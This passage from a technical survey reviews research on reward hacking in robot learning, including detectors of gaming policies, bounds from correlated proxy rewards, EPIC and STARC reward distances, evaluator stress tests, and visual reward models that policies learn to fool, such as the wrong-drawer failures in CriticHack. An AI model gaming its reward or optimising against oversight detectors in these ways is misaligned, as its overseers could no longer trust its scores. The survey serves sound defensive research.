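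The table gives two measures of success, with the result for the mean first and the result for the range second. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen problematic policy gets a higher score than a randomly chosen acceptable one, so guessing gives 50%. F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, as in the tests of stopping rules. The last column is calculated from the number of problematic policies.

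| Task and flaw in the reward | Problematic policies | AUROC | Best F1 | F1 from flagging every policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging, wrong weights | 7 of 10 | 81.0%, 76.2% | 0.824, 0.824 | 0.824 |
| Merging, speed measured only near the ramp | 9 of 16 | 74.6%, 57.1% | 0.818, 0.720 | 0.720 |
| Merging, speed in place of commute time | 7 of 23 | 55.4%, 71.4% | 0.646, 0.842 | 0.467 |
| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 9 of 12 | 88.9%, 74.1% | 0.900, 0.857 | 0.857 |
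| Epidemic, political cost left out | 6 of 13 | 59.5%, 88.1% | 0.750, 0.923 | 0.632 |

Neither score works on every task. In the epidemic task, the range does well but the mean is close to chance, possibly because the gaming policy differs from the trusted one mainly in timing, imposing restrictions before the public sees signs of infection. A few large differences widen the range but hardly change the mean. An engineer who doesn't know what kind of gaming to expect has no way to choose between the two scores.

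The F1 scores overstate how well the detectors work, because Pan and colleagues report the best score over all possible thresholds, and finding it requires the correct labels. Even with this advantage, in the first task both detectors only match a rule that flags everything, and the range detector does no better than that rule in two of the other tasks.

The labels also make the task easier, because one of the researchers sorted the policies by their true reward and left out the ambiguous ones, where a detector would be most useful. The samples are small, and the AUROC in the first row comes from only 21 pairs of policies. All the rewards were hand-written, but the detectors use only the policies, so they would work the same way with a learned reward.

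Pan and colleagues suggest adding a detector to the training objective to remove unwanted behaviour. They warn that training would then optimise the policy against the detector, so the detector would need to be robust to that optimisation.

### Gaming as doing worse than the reference policy

A reference policy can also define what counts as gaming. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) consider the definition by Skalse and colleagues too restrictive because almost no imperfect reward meets it. They call a reward a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. They count a policy as gaming the proxy if it was trained on the proxy and has a lower true return than the reference policy.

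The correlation requirement excludes rewards that nobody would have chosen, such as the true reward with its sign reversed. The comparison with the reference policy means that a mediocre result doesn't count as gaming if it improves on that policy. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* later built on this definition.

A learned reward can be gamed even if it correlates highly with the true reward. Over the 10,000 recordings of the kitchen arm, the learned reward overrates a single sweep, and its correlation with the true reward is 0.999. Yet the policy with the highest learned reward always sweeps, which lowers the average true reward from 0.80 to 0.

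Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on the change in true return:

(J_true(π) − J_true(π_ref)) / σ_true ≥ (1/r) × [(J_proxy(π) − J_proxy(π_ref)) / σ_proxy − √((1 − r²)χ²)]

Here J is the return scaled to an average reward per step, and each σ is the standard deviation of a reward under the reference policy. The χ² divergence measures how far the new policy's visits to states and actions depart from the reference policy's. It is the ratio of the new policy's visit frequency to the reference policy's, averaged over the new policy's visits, minus 1.

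The proof subtracts from each reward its mean under the reference policy and divides by its standard deviation, giving Z_true and Z_proxy. The part of the proxy that the true reward doesn't explain is Z_proxy − rZ_true, which has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 − r² under the reference policy. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, a change in visits can raise the average of this unexplained part by at most √((1 − r²)χ²). Any gain in the proxy beyond that amount must come from the true reward.

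For the kitchen arm, treating each behaviour as a single action, the theorem gives these results.

| Policy | Gain in learned reward | χ² | Lower bound on change in true reward | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always reaches the cup | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Always sweeps | 0.30 | 9,999 | −0.80 | −0.80 |

The bound certifies the good policy but not the gaming one, although the gaming policy has the higher learned reward. The reward's accuracy on the recordings is evidence that it scores reaching correctly, because reaching is common in them, but not that it scores sweeping correctly, because sweeping occurs only once.

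The weakness is that someone has to know r. An engineer could estimate it by having a person rate a sample of the reference policy's behaviour. But a random sample of 1,000 recordings would probably contain no sweeps. The learned and true rewards would agree on the whole sample, so the estimated correlation would be exactly 1 and the term that protects against sweeping would disappear.

The bound also gives a training objective, in which the policy maximises J_proxy − λ√χ² with λ = σ_proxy√(1 − r²). For the arm, λ is about 0.011, so always reaching scores 0.99 and always sweeping scores about 0.001. If the KL divergence replaces √χ² as the penalty, with the same weight, sweeping scores higher, at 0.999 against 0.994 for reaching. The KL divergence grows with the logarithm of how much more often a behaviour occurs. When a behaviour becomes 10,000 times as frequent, that logarithm is 9.2, while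 √χ² is about 100.

A low score on this bound doesn't prove that a policy is bad. Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases where some policy beats the reference policy under both rewards, yet the bound is never above zero. The theorem also doesn't apply to policies that visit states the reference policy never visits.

### State visits in place of actions

Chatbot training usually penalises differences in action probabilities, which Pan and colleagues' detectors also measure. Laidlaw and colleagues instead measure differences in how often policies visit each state, because small changes in action can lead to very different states. Suppose a robot in a hallway turns towards a staircase with probability 0.0001 at each step, and falls if it does. If training raises that probability to 0.01, the action probabilities change by less than one percentage point, but the chance of a fall within 100 steps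 rises from 1% to 63%.

In their example from the insulin simulator, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the reference policy in its actions, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. They prove that almost no penalty on action probabilities can give a general lower bound on the improvement in true reward. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, the distinction disappears because its actions don't affect later states.

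Visit frequencies are harder to calculate than action probabilities. Laidlaw and colleagues estimate the divergence from the output of a classifier trained to distinguish the two policies' visits. They alternate between training the policy and retraining the classifier. Tien and colleagues tried a similar penalty with a fixed classifier, which the policy appeared to game.

They tested the method in the traffic, epidemic and insulin simulators and the gridworld where a robot waters tomatoes. The table gives the median true reward over five random seeds, with the traffic and insulin figures in thousands.

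| Policy | Traffic | Epidemic | Insulin | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Trained on the proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| χ² penalty on states and actions visited | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

Every policy trained without a penalty did worse than the reference policy. The χ² penalty on visits improved on the reference policy in all four tasks, closing 86% of the gap to the policy trained on the true reward in the insulin task but only 11% in the epidemic task. In a fifth task, with a language model, the reference policy scored 16.37, compared with 9.16 after training without a penalty, 16.81 with the KL penalty and 16.94 with the χ² penalty.

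For each method, these figures use the penalty weight that gave the best true reward, which an engineer without access to the true reward couldn't identify. Laidlaw and colleagues report that penalties on visits worked over a wider range of weights than penalties on actions, which makes the choice of weight less critical. Only the language-model task used a learned reward, while the other tasks used proxies written by hand.

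Quantilisation is a simpler way to limit departure from the demonstrations. It imitates only the fraction q of them that score highest under the proxy, so no action becomes more than 1/q times as frequent as in the full set. Carey (2019) found in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that quantilisation always beat full optimisation of the proxy in three simulated tasks, but clearly beat plain imitation in only one.

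### Why departure alone does not show gaming

A distance between policies can't show whether a change in behaviour is gaming, because that depends on the true reward. In the insulin simulator, Pan and colleagues trained policies to minimise the patient's health risk and took the total cost of treatment as the true reward. Larger networks lowered the risk by giving more insulin, which cost more than it saved in hospital visits, so this was gaming. Laidlaw and colleagues used health as the true reward and a proxy that put more weight on saving insulin, so in their version giving too little insulin was gaming.

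A policy that gives somewhat more insulin than a trusted one could therefore be gaming in the first study and an improvement in the second. A detector that receives only the two policies would produce the same score in both. A better distance measure can't fix this, because the detector has no information about what the person wants.

Demonstrations have the same limitation. A policy that matches the demonstrators' visit counts only equals their return, so a better policy must have different counts. A tight enough distance threshold can keep losses small, but it also limits improvement. A looser one can let some gaming pass and still reject a very good new policy. The worst-case feature-count bound rejected a safe driver in this way, and the posterior bound wrongly flagged the best Breakout policy.

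The theorem of Laidlaw and colleagues avoids the problem by using the rise in learned reward as well as distance. It allows a large departure if the rise is big enough, given how closely the learned reward is known to follow the true one. Knowing how closely it does so requires someone who can recognise good behaviour or a reward that already describes it.

### Distance between reward functions

If a trusted reward is available, an engineer can compare the learned reward with it before training any policy. Rewards that look very different can produce the same optimal policy, so subtracting one from the other doesn't work. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduced a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) that ignores two kinds of difference that don't change the optimal policy.

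The first is potential shaping, the addition of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward. EPIC removes it by replacing each reward R with

C(R)(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + E[γR(s′,A,S′) − R(s,A,S′) − γR(S,A,S′)]

where S, A and S′ are random states and actions, drawn independently from distributions that the engineer chooses. If R contains the shaping term, the second term contributes −γΦ(s′) and the third contributes Φ(s), which cancel it. The averages of Φ that remain cancel each other.

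The other harmless difference is a change of scale or the addition of a constant. EPIC removes this by calculating the Pearson correlation ρ between the two converted rewards over a chosen set of transitions:

distance = √((1 − ρ)/2)

Rewards that are equivalent in these ways have a distance of 0, exactly opposite rewards have a distance of 1, and rewards with no linear correlation have a distance of 0.707. Tien and colleagues measured the distance between the true reward and the one learned by their larger reaching network. It was 0.210 on the training states, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.91, but 0.707 on the states that the network's policy visited.

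The choice of transitions matters for the same reason. Suppose that in the feeding task the true reward is −|x| and the learned reward is x, where x is the position the spoon moves to, measured from the mouth and negative in front of it. If the sampled positions are spread evenly over the 20 centimetres in front of the mouth, the EPIC distance is 0. If 1% of them are instead spread over the same distance behind the head, it is 0.19, and if half are, it is 0.71. An engineer who samples positions only from the demonstrations would conclude that the learned reward is perfect.

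Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance limits the regret of a policy optimal for the learned reward, even if the environment's dynamics change, provided the sampled transitions cover what the policies do. In their simulations, the distance also predicted whether training would succeed. EPIC is therefore useful for research on reward learning, where the experimenter has the true reward. Someone with a real robot would need a reference reward good enough to train on directly, and a second learned reward is a poor substitute because it may have the same error.

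Another problem with EPIC is that it combines states at random, so it may evaluate the reward for an impossible transition, such as an arm jumping across the kitchen in one step. A learned reward can take any value for such transitions. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2022) uses an approximate model of the environment to keep the comparison close to possible transitions.

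Skalse, Farnik and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, deal with another harmless change, which moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing their average. EPIC treats rewards that differ in this way as different because it doesn't use the probabilities of the outcomes. One of the STARC distances replaces each reward with

E[R(s,a,S′) + γV(S′)] − V(s)

where S′ follows the environment's real transition probabilities and V is the expected return of some fixed policy under R. Averaging over outcomes removes the third kind of difference, and the terms in V remove potential shaping. The method then scales the two results to the same size and measures the distance between them.

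A small STARC distance guarantees low worst-case regret, and a large one guarantees that worst-case regret is not low. To compute the distance, the engineer needs a reference reward and the environment's transition probabilities, and the result applies only to that environment.

### Labels for synthetic behaviour

A person can replace the reference reward if they are given the right behaviour to judge. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) presents ReQueST (reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization), a method that generates this behaviour in software before a robot carries it out.

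It starts by fitting a model of the environment to recordings of random actions. The model gives the probability p(τ) of any sequence of states and actions τ. An optimiser then searches for the sequence that maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

For one kind of query, J is the total learned reward, so the search produces the behaviour that a policy trained on this reward would aim for, which a person can then judge. If the kitchen arm were rewarded for speed, the result would be an arm spinning on the spot, and a person could mark it as useless without the real arm moving.

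ReQueST also generates sequences with the lowest learned reward, sequences on which an ensemble of reward networks disagrees, and sequences unlike any labelled so far. The person labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe, the networks retrain on the labels, and the cycle repeats until the reward stops changing. Sequences generated to maximise the reward don't depend on disagreement between the networks, so they can expose errors that all the networks share.

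Reddy and colleagues tested the method on a small navigation task in which an agent has to reach a goal in one corner of a square and avoid a trap in the opposite corner. The agent starts near the goal during reward learning and near the trap in the test. Two comparison methods collected labels only for states that a policy visited during reward learning. One used a policy that maximised the current learned reward, and the other used a policy that moved at random.

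They measured exposure to gaming by the false positive rate, the share of neutral or unsafe states that the reward model classified as good. They calculated it on a separate set of recordings of expert and random behaviour. The reward model trained with ReQueST rarely made this mistake. The comparison methods produced reward models that treated moving past the goal, towards the trap, as good. In the test, agents using those reward models failed 75% of the time, while the agent trained with ReQueST never entered the trap.

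The task was designed to need labels from places the agent didn't visit, so a large advantage is unsurprising. The simulated users always gave the correct label, and each result comes from three random seeds. The false positive rate is an average over a fixed set of recordings, but a policy needs only one wrongly rewarded region to exploit. The synthetic queries are designed to find such regions, so their results late in training may be better evidence than the rate.

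The weight λ determines how realistic the queries are. In the navigation task it had to be low because the trap was very unlikely in the training data. In a car-racing game with images, the best results came from allowing only sequences the model could produce, since people find unrealistic images hard to interpret and label. A robot arm would probably raise the same difficulty. A model trained on random movements may not represent the skilled movement a gaming policy would discover. A person judging the result from a synthetic camera view can also be misled in the same way as the evaluators who thought a hovering gripper had grasped an object.

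### Stress tests of the evaluator

Another way to examine a high score is to change something that shouldn't affect it. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) proposes this for both reinforcement learning and language models. The test makes controlled changes to a behaviour or text and measures how the score responds. The score is open to gaming if it depends on formatting or on a bug in the physics simulator, but the improvement is more likely to be real if the score depends on the content.

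For the kitchen arm, an engineer could replay a high-scoring execution in a simulator without the cup. The score for reaching should drop. If the score for spinning stays the same, the reward doesn't depend on the cup. Changing the colour of the table should make no difference. The engineer would also need to check that each change has the intended meaning, which Shihab and colleagues call a semantic validity audit. For example, if moving the camera also hides the cup, a lower score would be correct.

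The newest version of the paper, from January 2026, covers 15 reinforcement learning environments and five training algorithms. On 2,156 episodes labelled by experts, the test found 81.7% of the gaming episodes (its recall), and 78.4% of the episodes it flagged were gaming (its precision). On 1,200 examples from language models, recall was 78.6% and precision 74.2%.

The first version, *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (July 2025), reported the same precision and recall on the same number of episodes, but for a combination of six detectors that made no controlled changes. The reinforcement learning figures are therefore weak evidence that the stress tests work.

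Two of the six detectors compare the training reward with the true objective, one through their ratio and the other through their correlation. Removing either one lowers F1 from 0.80 to about 0.76, while removing any of the other four lowers it by at most 0.013. The two most useful detectors therefore need the true objective, which is not available on a real robot. The newest version still includes the correlation, and reports that this part transfers directly between reinforcement learning and language models, but that the controlled changes must be redesigned.

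According to the first version, three researchers and two industry practitioners first agreed on a true objective for each environment over three rounds of rating. Three experts then labelled the 2,156 episodes independently. Their agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.847, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. For the other 13,091 episodes, which had no expert labels, the researchers counted an episode as gaming if at least three of the six detectors flagged it. They acknowledge that this is circular and calculate precision and recall only from the expert labels.

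Precision also depends on how common gaming is. The experts found it in 21.3% of the episodes, some of which came from environments built to provoke it. Given the reported recall and precision, the detectors must have flagged about 6% of the episodes without gaming. If only 1% of a robot's episodes involved gaming, about 12% of the same detectors' alarms would be correct.

### What each check requires

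The checks differ in when an engineer can use them and in what has to be available first.

| Check | Earliest use | What the engineer has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from a trusted policy | After training, on simulated executions | A trusted policy and a threshold |
| Bound from correlated rewards | After training, or as a penalty during it | A reference policy and an estimate of r from true ratings of its behaviour |
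| EPIC and STARC | Before training | A reference reward and a set of transitions; for STARC, also the transition probabilities |
| Reward-maximising queries | Before training | A model of the environment and a person's labels |
| Stress tests | Once there is behaviour to score | Changes with a known effect on quality; for correlation tracking, the true objective |

When a robot's true reward is unknown, reward-maximising queries look the most practical of these checks before training, as long as a simulator or learned model can show the behaviour clearly. After training, the distance from a trusted policy can help decide which executions a person should watch. Measuring this distance requires no new labels, and the person can then judge whether the unfamiliar behaviour is better or worse.

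## Benchmarks of robot reward models on recorded executions

A simulator can report the exact position of a cup, but on a physical robot the evidence of success is usually a camera image. Engineers have therefore built rewards from whatever is easy to measure in the image. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* mentions rewards that track coloured pixels in part of the image to detect whether an object is in place. Such a rule can break when the lighting or the cup changes, and every new task needs another rule. A person can label each attempt instead, but this takes too much work for long training.

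A visual reward model is a single neural network meant to replace these separate rewards. It takes video frames of the robot and a written instruction, such as "put the cup on the shelf", and returns a score. Developers usually start with a vision-language model pretrained on internet data and train it further on robot recordings.

The score can take several forms. Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of the same vision-language model in *Large Reward Models*. The first returns progress from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, the second returns yes or no for whether the task is complete, and the third compares two frames and returns +1 if the later frame is closer to the goal and −1 if the earlier one is. Halfway through carrying the cup, the arm might get 0.5 from the first, "no" from the second and +1 from the third. Other models return a probability of success or a score from 1 to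 5 under a written rubric.

Progress labels can be assigned without human judgement of individual frames. Wu and colleagues took 11 evenly spaced frames from each recording and labelled them 0, 0.1 and so on up to 1. These labels measure elapsed time, so if the arm spends half the recording searching for a cup, the label reaches 0.5 before the arm has touched anything. They also work only for successful recordings, and a reward model has to recognise failures too.

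### Making failures out of successes

For *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) assembled 54,135 scored examples. Most came from Open X-Embodiment, a pool of about a million demonstrations on 22 kinds of robot. These demonstrations were successful, so they all got the top score of 5. Fewer than one in five examples came from RoboArena, where people run policies on physical robots and rate their progress from 0 to 100. Lee and colleagues converted those ratings to a scale of 1 to 5. All the failures that robots actually produced came from RoboArena.

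They made the other failures from the successful demonstrations, either by pairing a video with a different instruction or by keeping the instruction and cutting the video short. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot on the stove shows partial progress on "place pepper in the shelf" and no success on "clean the pot on the stove". To produce the false instructions, the vision-language model GPT-5 mini described each video and planned them, a smaller model wrote them, and GPT-5 mini checked the results.

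The rubric gives 1 for no relevant change, 2 for a small change, 3 for good progress that misses a major requirement or several requirements, 4 for missing one minor requirement, and 5 for meeting every requirement. The benchmark has 2,831 examples whose original task descriptions don't appear in the training data. A person reviewed each example and discarded those whose score the video didn't justify.

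Lee and colleagues measured accuracy by mean absolute error, the average distance between the predicted and correct scores. If the correct scores are 5, 1 and 3 and the model predicts 4, 1 and 5, the error is (1 + 0 + 2)/3 = 1. If all five scores were equally common, a model that always predicted 3 would have an error of 1.2. The team tested their own two models and 20 others, all released in 2025. In the table, 8B means eight billion parameters.

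| Model | Error, whole benchmark | Error, RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 0.851 | 1.234 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 1.607 | 1.443 |

The average errors don't show how much results differ between robots. RoboReward 8B had an error of 1.394 on recordings of a two-armed robot in Tokyo. Gemini 3 Pro's error was 0.37 on one set of pick-and-place recordings and 1.491 on a set in which the robot pushes objects without grasping them.

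GPT-5 mini's second place probably overstates its ability, because it had approved the benchmark's synthetic examples and the human reviewers saw its reasons while they checked the scores. On RoboArena, where people gave the scores, it did slightly worse than the general-purpose model from which RoboReward 8B was trained (0.862 against 0.847).

When Lee and colleagues trained the 4B model without synthetic failures, its error rose from 0.845 to 1.450 on the whole benchmark but fell slightly, from 0.806 to 0.797, on RoboArena, which supplies the real failures. They conclude that RoboArena, which uses one type of robot, covers too few situations to train a general model. The model may also have learned to recognise synthetic failures, since the same procedure made both its training data and most of its test data. These can look different from real failures, because a successful demonstration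 paired with a false instruction shows a robot competently doing another task, while a half-trained policy fumbles and drops things. The benchmark has no real failures from other robots, so it can't be used to distinguish these explanations.

### From benchmark accuracy to a trained robot

Lee and colleagues also used RoboReward 8B to train a physical WidowX arm. The arm started with a policy that imitated demonstrations, then trained for 6,000 steps per task and received a reward at the end of each attempt. The table gives success rates over 20 trials.

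| Source of the reward | Moving a toy monkey onto a towel | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

The visual reward clearly helped. It led to 10 successes in 20 trials, against 15 in 20 with a person's reward, but that gap could be chance (p = 0.19).

Some of Gemini Robotics-ER's mistakes would be easy for a person to spot. It gave a score of 5 out of 5 to an attempt that left the drawer closed and a 2 to one that opened it. It also gave a 5 when the gripper was still holding the monkey above the towel. When Lee and colleagues asked the model to describe the video of the closed drawer, its description included a grasp and a pull that the video didn't clearly show.

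In simulation, Lee and colleagues measured how well a reward model's accuracy on held-out recordings predicts the success of the policy trained with it. Across three tasks and several versions of a reward model, the correlation was 0.83. The versions were saved at different stages of training, and one had not been trained on the task at all, so their accuracies probably covered a wide range. This may explain why the result differs from that of Tien and colleagues, whose rewards had over 90% test accuracy but trained bad policies. A test can separate poor reward models from decent ones without showing which of the decent ones a policy will game. On a physical arm, Thiruvenkadam and colleagues found much weaker correlations.

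### Learning from comparisons

*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) trains a reward model on more than a million recordings of people and 21 kinds of robot. During training, the model receives an instruction and two videos and predicts which video carries out the instruction better. The training uses comparisons because a failed attempt is easy to rank below a successful one, but its progress at each moment is hard to judge. The model also predicts progress and completion at each frame of the first video.

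The pairs come from existing recordings and need no new human comparisons. Some contain a success and a failure at the same task. Others contain videos of two different tasks with the instruction for only one, and the model learns to give the other video zero progress. A third kind pairs a video with a copy that runs partly backwards, so that the cup returns to the table. The learned Atari rewards apparently used length as a sign of quality, but this model can't because every video has eight frames.

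Liang and colleagues tested the models on recordings from three universities. None of these recordings were in the models' training data. They measured the correlation between predicted progress and time in successful recordings. They also used Kendall's τ to measure how well each model ranked failed, mediocre and successful attempts at the same task. Kendall's τ is the number of pairs of attempts that the model ranks correctly minus the number it ranks wrongly, divided by the total number of pairs.

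| Model | Correlation with time | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Robometer, trained on progress only | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| Robometer, with comparisons but no failed recordings | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Robometer, complete | 0.94 | 0.64 |

The version trained only on progress has a higher correlation with time than RoboReward but ranks attempts worst. A model that returned the fraction of the video elapsed would have a perfect correlation but couldn't tell success from failure. Ranking is the more useful test, and both the comparisons and the failed recordings improved the ranking.

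Without ties, a τ of 0.64 means the model ranks 82% of pairs correctly. A tie counts as neither right nor wrong, which puts RoboReward at a disadvantage because it has only five possible scores. On RoboReward's own benchmark, a version of Robometer trained on RoboReward's data had an error of 0.75, between those of the 4B and 8B versions of RoboReward.

Liang and colleagues also found that RoboReward often gave the maximum score when a physical arm that had to move a bowl in a cluttered scene handled something else. It did so even though its rubric gives handling the wrong object as an example of a score of 1. While a policy trained on these scores, 45 of the 51 attempts that RoboReward scored as successes were not successes. Each false success ended the attempt and rewarded the arm for handling the wrong object, so training reinforced the mistake.

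In a separate run with Robometer as the reward, all 18 reported successes were real. Each model had trained its own policy, so the two models evaluated different attempts, and 18 correct reports are compatible with a false report rate of up to 15%. In later experiments, policies trained against Robometer did produce wrong-object failures. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the model may miss rare failures and that it can't detect contact forces or a loose grasp until the effect is visible.

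### Ranking, thresholds and rare errors

AUROC, which Pan and colleagues used to evaluate detectors of problematic policies, can also evaluate reward models on recordings graded only as success or failure. It is then the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, with a tie counting as half. Suppose a model gives three successful attempts by the kitchen arm scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two failures scores of 0.7 and 0.2. It ranks five of the six success-failure pairs correctly, placing only the success scored 0.6 below the failure scored 0.7, so AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

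AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving all five scores leaves it at 0.83, but a robot that stops when the score passes 0.5 would then never stop. In a calibrated model, about 80% of the attempts that score 0.8 succeed, and the same holds for other scores. Choosing a threshold also means trading missed failures against rejected successes. On 100 recordings from a Franka arm, averaged over seven tasks, Robometer flagged 77% of failures and passed 70% of successes, compared with 69% and 63% for RoboReward 4B.

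With enough varied recordings, a benchmark can measure ranking and calibration well for the kinds of behaviour it contains, but not for behaviour that a policy discovers later by maximising the score. Suppose a benchmark has 100 failures, and the model scores 99 of them below every success and one above every success. AUROC is 0.99, but training a policy to maximise the score will favour the one failure that scores highest. A low mean absolute error can hide the same problem, as with the kitchen arm's one overrated sweep.

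### Three ways to validate a reward model

*No Free Checker* surveys about 150 verifiers, a term that covers reward models, success detectors, safety filters and anything else that scores a robot's behaviour. It finds that researchers validate verifiers by measuring their agreement with people on fixed recordings, by training a policy on them and measuring the result, or by searching for behaviour that they score highly by mistake.

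The validation a verifier needs depends on how engineers use its scores. Good average accuracy is enough for choosing training recordings or ranking finished policies, because nobody has selected the candidates for their ability to fool the verifier. If the scores serve as a training reward or decide whether a robot may act, the verifier must not give wrongly high scores to any behavior that a search can find.

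According to the survey, this last question is largely unstudied in robotics, unlike in language model research. Developers report how well their own reward models resist gaming, but the survey found no shared benchmark that compares reward models on this point. Its literature search ended in early July 2026, so it doesn't cover later work.

Agreement rates also depend on where the recordings come from. In one case the survey describes, a verifier's accuracy differed by eight percentage points between real and neural-network-generated videos of the same tasks.

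### Alarms calibrated on a frozen policy

Some failure detectors use a method called conformal prediction to guarantee a limit on the false alarm rate. For the kitchen arm, an engineer could record 99 successful attempts, sort them by the detector's failure score, and set the alarm to sound above the 95th smallest score. If the next successful attempt comes from the same pool, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions in the ranking. Five of those positions are above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%. This holds for any detector and any distribution of scores.

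The guarantee limits false alarms but not missed failures. A detector that gave every attempt the same score would satisfy it and never sound an alarm. SAFE, a detector the survey describes, calculates its failure score from the robot policy's internal activations and sets a threshold for each moment of the task in a similar way. Its guarantee can fail on tasks missing from the calibration data.

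The detector's guarantee also weakens when a policy trains against the detector. If an engineer adds a penalty for high failure scores, the policy shifts towards behaviour with low scores, including any failures the detector misses. Its new attempts then no longer come from the pool used to set the threshold. Recalibrating once helps only until the next round of training. Some methods recalibrate continuously, but their guarantee holds only in the long run. The survey derives this weakening from the theorem's assumption, which doesn't determine how large the effect is on a real robot.

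### What developers should report

*No Free Checker* proposes nine metrics. The first six are for any verifier used to select recordings or policies, and the last three are for verifiers that a policy optimises against.

| Metric | What to report |
|---|---|
| Number of executions | The independent count behind every success rate |
| Errors by type | False positives and false negatives separately, with the number of labels |
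| Source of the executions | A person's control, a script or the policy under evaluation |
| Agreement with people | The rate, the number of labels and the agreement between two annotators |
| Calibration | For each range of scores, the score minus the observed success rate |
| Transfer to other robots | Error on a new robot minus error on the training robots |
| Gain that transfers | The gain according to other verifiers, divided by the gain according to the training verifier |
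| Error over training | Error on executions from the first and last versions of the policy |
| False positives under search | Wrongly accepted executions found by searching for them |

To calculate how much of the gain transfers, an engineer scores the policy before and after training with both the reward model used in training and a panel of verifiers not used in training. If the training model's score rises from 0.4 to 0.8 and the panel's score rises from 0.4 to 0.5, a quarter of the gain transfers. However, the panel can make the same errors as the training model, like the three visual reward models that failed to detect the lid hitting the bowl.

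Human labels on the trained policy's executions avoid that problem, and a few labels may be enough. Finding a failure that occurs in one of 10,000 recordings takes about 30,000 labels for a 95% chance of success. If training on a reward that overrates this failure makes it occur in half of the robot's executions, five labels have a 97% chance of including it.

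## Training against visual reward models in simulation and on a physical robot

Luo, Xu and colleagues, in *CriticHack* (2026), trained robot policies on scores from Robometer and RoboReward-8B and measured the results independently of both models. The reward models scored successes above failures, and the robot's success rate rose during training, but the robot also became more likely to carry out the instruction on the wrong object. Engineers usually trust a visual reward model if it meets the first two conditions.

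### Opening the wrong drawer

In the main task, a simulated arm has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm. The upper drawer starts partly open. If the arm fails the task but pulls the upper drawer out more than 20 mm further, the execution counts as a wrong-object failure. These labels come from the simulator's record of joint positions, which the reward models never receive.

The arm runs a diffusion policy, a network that starts from random noise and turns it into a short sequence of motor commands. Luo and colleagues first trained this policy to imitate demonstrations. They then trained it further for 40 rounds of 126 attempts with PPO, a policy gradient method that limits the size of each update. After each attempt, Robometer received eight camera frames and the instruction, and its estimated probability of success became the reward. In a control experiment, the reward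 was true task completion, which is how far the middle drawer had opened as a fraction of 54 mm.

Before this training, the policy succeeded in 17.2% of 512 test executions, and 14.1% were wrong-object failures. The table gives the changes in percentage points with 95% intervals.

| Reward used in training | Runs | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 ± 3.4 | +10.9 ± 3.6 |
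| RoboReward-8B | 3 | +5.9 ± 4.7 | +11.6 ± 3.8 |
| Robometer's published training recipe | 3 | +5.7 ± 3.2 | +11.1 ± 3.4 |
| True task completion | 5 | +13.9 ± 4.4 | +1.6 ± 3.6 |

Success rose under every reward. Wrong-object failures rose under all the learned rewards, but their change in the control was not distinguishable from zero. The task, starting policy and optimiser were the same, so the difference comes from the reward. Luo and colleagues later added three runs each for Robometer and the control. Wrong-object failures rose by at least 7.4 points in all eight Robometer runs and by no more than 4.1 points in any of the eight control runs (p = 0.0002).

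Robometer's published recipe rewards the robot for progress at each step and ends the attempt once the estimated probability of success exceeds 0.6. On a separate set of drawer executions, the estimate exceeded this threshold in 89% of wrong-object failures but only 73% of real successes.

Whether the robot improved overall depends on both its success rate and how much harm a wrong-object failure does. Suppose a success is worth 1, an attempt that achieves nothing is worth 0, and opening the wrong drawer is worth −c. Robometer training then changed the average true reward by 0.102 − 0.109c, which is negative if c is above 0.94. Someone who minds the wrong drawer opening as much as they value the right one opening would have been slightly better off with the untrained policy.

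Watching a few executions might not reveal the change either. At the final rate of 25%, a person watching ten executions would have a 94% chance of seeing a wrong-object failure, but the starting policy also produced such failures. The person would need to label about 200 executions from each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise from 14% to 25%.

### Why Robometer's accuracy looked good

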